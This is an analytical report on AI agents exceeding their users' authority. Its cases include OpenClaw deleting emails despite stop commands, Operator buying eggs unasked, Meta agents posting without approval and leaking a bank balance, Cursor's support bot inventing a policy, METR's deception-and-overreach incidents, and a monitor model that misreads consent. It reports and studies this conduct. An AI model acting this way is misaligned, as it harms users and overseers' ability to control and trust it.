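Limits enforced by software are reliable but crude. They can block all deletions, but a simple rule cannot identify the emails a particular user would want to keep. Anyone who wants an agent to delete only some emails has to approve the deletions or trust the model's choice.

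### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

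The agent started deleting and archiving emails in Yue's real inbox without approval. Screenshots on Simon Willison's blog show that she told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. It continued issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

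Yue blamed compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the harness compresses the earlier text. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said her instruction was lost in the process. By her account, the model still had a task about archiving and deleting emails, but not the condition attached to it.

This diagnosis is Yue's own, and though plausible, it doesn't explain everything. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. Losing the original instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after three new messages. The harness may not have passed those messages to the model while commands were running, but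 that is a guess.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, and it replied that it did and had violated the rule. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, also describes the agent as ignoring her commands. But the agent's reply is no better as evidence than a chatbot's assurance that a court case is real, because Yue's question repeated the rule. The model could have given the same answer whether or not it still had the original instruction.

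The agent also wrote a new rule into its memory file, requiring explicit approval before any bulk operation. A rule in a file may be harder to lose than one in a conversation, but it is still text that the model may not follow. Yue had only asked for suggestions, which required only read-only access to the mailbox. With that access, the agent could not have deleted any emails, even after losing her instruction.

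### What each kind of approval stops

A permission prompt gives the user the most control, because it lets the user stop an action that nobody thought to forbid in advance. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change and command by default, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This protection depends on the user reading the prompt and understanding what the command will do.

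A standing permission removes both the interruption and the check. This is fairly safe when the permission covers something narrow, such as running a program that tidies the layout of code, but many users grant far more. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Many of those rules allowed nearly any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

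Users can also misunderstand the permissions they have granted. Mint reports that a reviewer who had chosen "Always" for Meta's Muse agent still expected it to ask him before accepting an offer for his keyboard.

An agent with read-only access cannot change or delete anything, but it can still read material that its task does not require. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for a quarterly target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, searched outside the workspace and opened a private finance file. If an agent also has a tool for sending messages, it can pass on what it has read.

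A spending limit caps the loss from a purchase but does not make the purchase more likely to be right. An agent with a limit of $100 per purchase can still buy the wrong $90 item, and can do so ten times unless the total is also limited. Some costs may not count toward the limit. For example, Jason Yeh's cancellation fee would not have counted if the reservation was free to make. A spending limit also does not apply when an agent sells something, because the agent is receiving money rather than spending it.

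### Approving by habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. An earlier post by the company put the rate at 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts the approval rate with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject. The difference may mean that users review plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while there is little to disagree with in a routine command.

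Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

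The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. It is harder to explain by the artificial setting why they refused less often as a session went on. This decline suggests that asking more often can make each prompt less effective.

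Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. They approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic research reposted by CFA UK. Interrupting works only if the user is watching and the stop command takes effect. Yue was watching, but her messages did not stop the agent.

### A second model as the approver

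To address the problem of users approving actions out of habit, Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. In August, the company began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Some actions, such as reading files and editing within the project folder, don't need this review. For the rest, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

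In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 and let 110 through.

Auto mode did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The software enforces the reviewing model's decision, but that decision depends on how the model interprets ordinary language.

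All these figures come from Anthropic, which was explaining why its customers should accept a new default. But it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Three studies and what their percentages measure

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on simulated tasks, as did Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected complaints from users in *Babysitting AI Agents*. The studies appeared in October and November 2026, and their headline figures are percentages of quite different things.

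| Study | Material | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 286 tasks, 4 models, 6,864 runs | 19.2% | Test runs in which the agent took a listed unauthorised action |
| Mittal and colleagues | 163,487 Reddit posts | 7.5% acted outside the task; 4.2% took a consequential step without asking; 1.2% asked needlessly | 6,623 failures that users reported |
| Cao and colleagues | 648 tasks, 13 models, 25,207 runs | 3% to 61%, depending on the model | Test runs with at least one breach |

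#### Tasks built from known failures

Zhang and colleagues started with 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. They turned each into a task and created 242 variations. For every task, they listed what counted as completing it and which actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the answer but also posted some of the user's sensitive code there.

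The test covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. The software left the forbidden actions possible so that the test would measure whether the models respected limits stated in words. Violation rates ranged from 10.5% for one combination using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

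The paper's test design does not support its claim that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. Every task came from a known failure or a variation on one, and included some pressure to overstep, so the rate on everyday errands could be much lower. But the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so an agent could overstep in some other way and still pass.

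In the study's 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their permission in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. Protecting agents against attackers would therefore still leave much of this overstepping.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the whole difference, because a model may be more likely to ask on tasks where it would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, while a real user who approves by habit would refuse far fewer.

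#### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal and colleagues used an AI classifier to search posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about programming or running AI models, between January 2025 and June 2026. It found 4,367 posts that described an agent departing from what its user expected. Some posts described several failures, for a total of 6,623. The most common failure, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress.

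The 7.5% figure for acting outside the task therefore means 498 of those 6,623 failures, and it excludes successful tasks. If nobody had complained about agents running without progress, the same 498 reports would have made up 8.9% of the total, with no change in how often agents overstepped. The researchers say they did not use Reddit to estimate how common the failures are.

They also surveyed 73 experienced users, asking each about five kinds of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it. One likely reason is that people cannot complain about failures they do not notice, and participants considered unauthorized actions by agents both serious and hard to spot.

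Reports of an agent taking a consequential step without asking outnumbered reports of needless asking 276 to 81. Participants rated needless asking among the least serious failures, so users may rarely post about it. It can still do harm if it leads people to approve prompts without reading them.

Participants who had experienced a failure most often suggested changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their suggestions. When the failure involved the agent's authority, they were more likely to suggest changing its permissions, which is the more dependable fix when software can enforce the limit.

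#### Tempting shortcuts

Cao and colleagues gave agents tasks with a permitted route and a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. For instance, an agent drafting a follow-up email had the contact details it needed but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox, which nobody had told it to do. The study based its limits on professional norms as well as explicit rules, so people might disagree about whether some actions were breaches.

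Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed a limit in 57% of runs and the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 61%. Both completed more than 90% of their tasks. Llama 4 Maverick crossed a limit least often, in 3% of runs, partly because it completed only 27% of its tasks.

The researchers call their benchmark a stress test because a task passed the automatic screening only if agents took a forbidden step in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B performed half of those trials, which may have contributed to its high score later. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without a breach, so most tasks did not force agents to overstep.

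For nearly every model, the most common breach was reading more data than the task required. Read-only access would not have prevented this. An agent's access has to be limited to specific folders or records instead of everything its user can see, and someone has to work out which ones before the task begins.

### METR's collection of incidents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects individual cases instead of calculating a rate. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Zhang and colleagues also started with 44 cases, but the two collections are separate. METR published its list in May 2026 as part of a report on risks from AI companies' internal agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

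Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and picked the most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

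METR grades each incident on overreach and deception. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. If Yue's diagnosis is right, the incident with her inbox would not count as overreach, because the agent no longer had the instruction it broke.

Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs of their actions. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

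## Messages sent to customers, colleagues and outsiders

When a company lets a chatbot answer customers directly, nobody catches its mistakes before they are sent. In the best-known dispute over such a mistake, Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars.

### Air Canada's refund policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied within a week for a refund of the difference. The airline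 refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the claim to a body that decides small claims in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means causing a loss through a careless false statement. Moffatt had to prove five things, and Rivers accepted all of them:

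- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The statement was untrue or misleading, since it contradicted the airline's policy.
- The airline was negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, having no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
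- The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the decision. Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and the airline gave him no information about it. He mainly addressed the airline's argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. He rejected it because Air Canada had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to double-check. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might therefore do better. But Rivers also wrote that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, so such a defence would probably not help much.

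Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that a chatbot is part of the website, and that it makes no difference whether information comes from a chatbot or a fixed page. Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped the airline much either, since businesses are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. A chatbot also has no money, so a customer who could claim only against it would get nothing.

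The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not supply a copy. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. His calculation contains two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour, and his figures add up to $670.88.

Lawyers cite the decision often, but it has limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. *Moffatt v. Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Nobody established that the chatbot was a language model, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release. The wrong answer may have been a script that an employee wrote. The case is therefore a limited precedent on who is liable for an automated answer, but it is not evidence of hallucination. Vogel reports that California has since barred companies by statute from avoiding civil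 liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

### The policy Cursor did not have

The AI support bot for Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere, emailed customers about a login policy that did not exist. In April 2025, Cursor started logging customers out when they switched between devices. Those who wrote to support got an email from "Sam", the bot, saying this was expected behaviour under a new login policy, according to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

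The answer was believable because it explained a problem customers had experienced. Some cancelled their subscriptions over it. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that customers could use Cursor on several machines and that the email was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". A bug on slow connections appears to have caused the problem, according to The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

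Moffatt could have found the true rule by following a link, but Cursor's customers had nothing similar to check, because companies don't normally list policies they don't have. The customers could only compare experiences with each other or wait for an employee to answer.

Cursor refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI-written support emails. A label is fairer to customers than a human name and gives them a reason to ask for a person, but they still cannot tell from it whether the answer is right. Checking replies about policy against a list, which an employee has to keep current, would address the error itself.

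### A reply on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on a company forum. The agent replied on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal messages and an incident report. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, and its advice was wrong, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*. An employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours afterwards unauthorised staff could reach systems holding sensitive company and user data.

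Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information and said that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* notes that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach. Because those issues are not public, outsiders cannot tell how much the agent contributed to the exposure.

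The agent posted its advice on the forum without authorisation, but the harm came when an employee followed that advice without adequately checking it. A permission prompt would have let the engineer block the post, but the engineer had asked the agent for help with the question and may not have noticed that the answer was wrong. The employee who followed the advice had a later and better chance to prevent the harm, for instance by asking a colleague who knew the system to review the change first.

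The Decoder reports that the agent's post was labeled as AI-generated and that the employee acted on it anyway. This is a reason not to expect too much from labels like Cursor's, though the employee may have overlooked this one. The engineer later proposed clearer labels and a rule that agents must ask before acting for someone, according to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents kept by Oso, which sells security software for agents.

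### Shane Mac's bank balance

Shane Mac, who runs the software company XMTP Labs, wanted a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. Using Grok Bot, a personal agent from SpaceXAI, he gave one agent, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his accounts and connected another, "Chief of Staff", to his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. He told Personal CFO to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team" (Heaton, 2026, *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*).

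In October 2026 an AI agent posted its first report on Mac's personal finances in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team". The report listed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*. Mac's head of product told him about it, thinking he had meant to post the company's balance. Other executives could see the figures for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*.

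The agent's read-only access prevented it from moving money, but it could still pass on the balances. Accounts differ on how the balances reached Slack. Heaton writes that all of Mac's agents shared the same connections, so connecting one to Slack connected the rest. Heute reports that the finance agent had no Slack access but could communicate with the agent that did, and that the second agent selected the executive channel as a suitable place for a report from a "CFO". Mint attributes the choice of channel to the similar names.

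These explanations can overlap, but they need different fixes. Separate logins would have helped if the agents shared connections. If one agent passed the report to another, Mac would also have needed to limit what they could exchange. Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. He also disconnected his bank, calendars, payment services and Google account.

Mac had approved the report, but it went to the wrong destination. A prompt to confirm sending it to "Exec-team" might not have prevented the mistake, because that name is so close to the one he had chosen. A software rule that let the finance agent write only to one private chat would have been safer.

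Mint reports that agents typically ask before major steps such as purchases and deletions but may otherwise act without asking. By that standard, a message can count as minor even if it discloses a bank balance. Oso lists a case in which Chris Boyd, a software engineer, connected the agent OpenClaw to his iMessage account to automate a daily news digest. The agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. A daily digest needs only one message a day to a known recipient, so a cap on messages and recipients would have stopped nearly all of this without checking the messages' content.

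Agents have also contacted institutions on a user's behalf. Vogel mentions an agent that phoned a bank, without authorisation, to file a complaint. A bank that receives such a call has to work out whether its customer actually has a complaint.

### Did ChatGPT email the FBI?

On 20 September 2026, X user Katie Miller shared screenshots of a Reddit user's complaint that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI without permission. Her post drew more than 8.2 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026), which found no independent evidence that such an email was sent. The original Reddit post is gone, and Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* could not verify the claim either.

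The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT replying that it searched the user's connected Gmail account for FBI contacts, wrote an email, sent it and received a "SENT" confirmation. This is weak evidence, because anyone can edit a screenshot and a chatbot's description of its own actions is unreliable. The same problem applied to the description from Summer Yue's agent, but her screenshots also showed the commands running.

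One commenter dismissed the story on the ground that ChatGPT can only chat. That is a poor reason for disbelief in 2026, when people routinely connect AI assistants to their email. But the claim still needs evidence on four separate points:

- **That the email exists.** The account holder could show the original message from the Sent folder with its full technical headers, which record the time and a unique identifier.
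- **That ChatGPT sent it.** Google's records would need to show that the request came through ChatGPT's connection. A message in the Sent folder looks much the same if the user wrote it.
- **That the user had not allowed it.** This requires the complete conversation, including tool calls and any approvals, together with the permission settings at the time.
- **That the FBI received it.** Only the FBI or its mail system could confirm that, but ChatGPT would have acted without permission even if the email had bounced.

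The Meta and Mac cases are better supported than the FBI claim, which remains unverified. Meta confirmed its incident, and reporters saw internal documents. Mac described his case publicly under his own name, and an employee had sent him a screenshot of the Slack post.

### Law, accounting and medical practices

Few public accounts describe a client or patient receiving an AI message that nobody at the practice had approved. In June 2026 the accountancy body ICAEW published *AI agents behaving badly*, a set of warnings for its profession. Its examples include a drive-through restaurant, a car rental software company and Yue's inbox, but no accounting practice. The incidents Oso lists under uncontrolled agents also include no law firm, accountancy or medical practice.

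According to a post on hey.paris, a customer of the Australian bank CBA asked for the contact details of Secretlab, which makes chairs. A bank employee asked ChatGPT and passed on the phone number it gave without checking it. The number was real but belonged to a director of Secret Lab, an unrelated company that also banked with CBA. The account comes from Secret Lab.

Automatic meeting notes could easily cause similar trouble. A note-taking tool can join a video call, transcribe it and email a summary to everyone on the calendar invitation, which may include people who should not read it. For example, a client may leave a call early while the lawyers stay on to discuss weaknesses in the case. If the tool keeps recording and sends everyone the full notes, the client can read that discussion, and so can anyone invited from the other side. It is safer to set the tool to send the notes only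 to the host, who can then cut them and choose the recipients.

Confidentiality probably hides some cases. Mac could tell his story because the information was his own, but a doctor who sends one patient's details to another cannot publicly describe the mistake in detail without risking a second disclosure. The patient may not want attention either. A practice can report the error to the people affected, its insurer and a regulator without any of them publishing it.

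A practice may also not know that an agent is involved. Heaton, whose firm sells reviews of app access, notes that Microsoft 365 by default lets users give an app access to their own mailbox. A secretary or junior accountant could therefore connect a personal agent to client email without asking anyone. If the agent later sent a client the wrong document, the message would come from a familiar address, and the client might blame human carelessness.

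The shortage of cases could also mean that these professions rarely let AI send messages unsupervised, or that their staff catch the mistakes. It is impossible to tell from public reports which explanation is right. Regulators that already receive reports of misdirected messages could ask whether an AI tool chose the recipient or sent the message, and publish the totals without names.

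## Purchases, transfers and deals made by AI agents

In February 2025 an AI agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs that its user had only asked it to find. When an agent buys something or agrees to a deal, the other party expects money or goods, and the user may owe them even if the agent acted without permission.

### Operator's eggs

Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through its own web browser, by asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to compare prices, and Fowler did not think about the credit cards he had saved in those accounts.

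Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He had walked away from his computer when his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees added $18.24.

OpenAI's stated rule was that Operator would ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company admitted that Operator had made a mistake and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests that the model itself had to recognise when to ask, which would make the rule more like an instruction than a software limit. Fowler's remark about adding eggs may have confused the model, though it concerned another shop and he only wanted to see a price.

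A spending limit could have stopped the order, depending on who enforced it. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some fees. A $25 limit enforced by the card company would have blocked the order, but Operator would have let it through if it had checked the limit against its own reading of the price. Fowler could also have removed his saved cards before logging in, since the agent only needed to see prices.

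The eggs arrived, and Fowler's column mentions no refund.

### Matt Robb's keyboard

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber in Toronto, let Meta's Muse agent handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including a Logitech keyboard priced at CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse accepted CA$10 for the keyboard without asking him and gave the buyer his home address, according to Lautier's *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*. Mint puts the accepted offer at $600 but also mentions an error in the price display. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Robb complained of a "lowball" price and $600 would be far above the listed one.

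The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account before it notified Robb of what had happened.

Robb objected that he had not approved the deal or the sharing of his address. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied on X that in similar complaints Muse had always turned out to have followed direct instructions and asked for permission properly.

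After going through the records with Meta, Robb added that Muse had let him choose during setup whether to approve messages to Marketplace buyers once or permanently, and that he had chosen "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. The replies followed a template containing the pickup address, which he had entered himself. Robb had still expected Muse to ask before it accepted a particular offer or arranged a visit. Singleton said that Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls", while Robb said the company would make the permission prompt clearer, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

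By then, Robb and Meta agreed about which setting he had chosen and disagreed mainly about what a reasonable person would think it covered. Meta's finding comes from its own review, but Robb's admission supports it, and the admission is more credible because it weakened his original complaint. The sale therefore looks more like the result of a badly worded permission than an unauthorised act, though Meta may still be at fault because it designed the prompt.

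Robb's permission let Muse send Marketplace messages, whatever they committed him to. A reply confirming that a keyboard is still for sale and a reply accepting an offer for it are both Marketplace messages, but only the second makes a deal. Meta states that Muse asks before sensitive actions such as purchases, but Muse apparently treated the pickup as part of the task Robb had given it, according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. A better permission prompt would have let Robb approve routine answers while keeping decisions about prices and meetings for himself.

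The reply "Yep I'm here!" was a separate failure. Even with permission to send messages, Muse should not have said that Robb was home without checking. Muse later suggested changing the automatic replies to prevent this. Robb proposed labelling them "Sent By Muse", which would at least have let the buyer know that the assurance came from software.

Robb lost little money, but he cannot make his address private again. The buyer wasted a half-hour drive. The two men later cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer returned and bought something else.

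### Lobstar Wilde's gift

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave his own experimental agent, Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency wallet on 20 February 2026. The agent was supposed to turn $50,000 into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. It also held a large amount of LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a joke-themed token that people buy mostly to speculate).

Two days later an X user calling himself Treasure David asked the agent for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat his uncle's tetanus, which he blamed on a lobster. The request was worth roughly $300 to $350, but the agent sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, around 5% of the total supply. About 52,439 tokens would have matched the request, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies*, so the agent sent roughly a thousand times too many.

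In a post quoted by ForkLog, the agent gave a different intention, saying it had tried to send "four dollars" and had accidentally sent its "entire holdings". It may have confused dollars with SOL. Edge & Node's *the 450000 lesson no one asked for* reports that a post-mortem attributed the mistake to a session crash that had reset the agent, and ruled out a deliberate attack with planted instructions. One X user suggested that the agent had misread a figure in the millions as thousands, which would fit the size of the error but is only a guess.

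Reports value the transfer at either about $250,000 or about $441,000, depending on when they take the tokens' market price. The tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them. After the story spread, buyers pushed up the price, and the same tokens reached about $442,000, as ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* explains. SolanaFloor and an incident-monitor entry, OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, use the later value.

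Treasure David sold his tokens within about 15 minutes and received around $40,000, because there were too few buyers to absorb so many at the quoted price. (Cryptoast reports that he sold only some of them.) Pash's agent would have had the same problem selling them, so $40,000 is a better estimate of the loss than either headline figure.

There is no report that anyone returned the tokens. A wallet-enforced limit on each transfer could have allowed a gift of a few hundred dollars and blocked this one. Edge & Node criticises the lack of such a limit in agents with live wallets, but Pash advises developers not to put guardrails on agents and to let them have fun. He had given the agent control of the wallet, so it was probably allowed to make a small gift, and the error was in the amount.

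The transfer may also have been a marketing stunt, which Edge & Node does not rule out. The agent joked that the transfer had been its best advertising campaign so far. Public blockchain records can show that the tokens moved, but not that anyone meant to send fewer.

### Who has to honour the deal

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under Section 14, two computer programs, which the Act calls electronic agents, can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A program and a person can also form one. The Act's official comments treat the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

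Section 14 removes one defence, that no human being looked at the deal, and leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. It does not specifically address a program that ignored its user's instructions. Section 10 protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. That would not help Fowler, because his problem was with his own agent. General contract law may still release a person from a mistaken deal, especially if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. An order for a million eggs might qualify, but Instacart had no reason to question an order for a dozen.

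Courts could also draw on the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a person may be bound by a representative who exceeded their permission if the person's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the representative had permission. The doctrine developed for human representatives, and US agency law does not normally treat software as a legal agent. But the reasoning applies easily to AI agents, because a shop that receives an order from a logged-in account with a saved card cannot tell that the user told the agent only to look.

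The keyboard buyer was in a similar position. He wrote to Robb's account, which Robb had connected to Muse, and received an acceptance from it. He had no way to know that Robb expected Muse to ask first. Ontario, where Robb lives, also has a statute that allows electronic agents to make contracts. The buyer would have had a decent argument that he was entitled to the keyboard for CA$10, though it probably wouldn't have been worth suing over.

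If users could escape any deal by blaming their agents, sellers would have to distrust every order that might come from one. Users could also keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones. But holding users to every deal makes them bear the losses caused by badly designed agents that they cannot inspect. This difficulty did not arise in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, because the company that had to pay had itself put the chatbot on its website.

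### Getting the money back

A user who owes the seller nothing can usually ask for a refund, but will find it harder to dispute the charge as unauthorised. US federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Fowler had logged Operator in to an account that held his card, and he received the eggs. Each fact would weaken a claim that the purchase was unauthorised, even though he had never asked for it.

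Debit cards and transfers from personal bank accounts fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a consumer gives another person a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers generally do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary on the regulations applies this rule even to a relative or colleague who spends more than the consumer allowed.

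Congress wrote these definitions with people in mind, and how they apply to AI agents is unsettled. A user might argue that they can't have given a card to an AI agent because software is not a "person". The bank could reply that if the agent is only a tool, the user made the payment, as if they had clicked the button themselves. If the company running the agent made the payment, the bank could reply that the user gave that company access. Either way, the user may have to bear the loss or recover it from the agent's provider.

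Fowler would have had a stronger claim against OpenAI than against his card company, because OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask for confirmation and admitted that it didn't. He would still have had to overcome any limits on liability in OpenAI's terms, and for a loss as small as $31.43, a voluntary refund is the only remedy worth pursuing.

### Proving what the agent was allowed to do

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may have accepted an access token (a digital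 pass that lets a program use an account) that the user approved weeks earlier for purchases in general.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into precise limits, have the user approve them, and sign them digitally. A reference number would link the signed limits to the records of every company involved. At checkout, the retailer would compare the purchase with the limits and refuse it if the user had ruled out buying. This would have stopped the order in Fowler's case, even though Operator never asked him.

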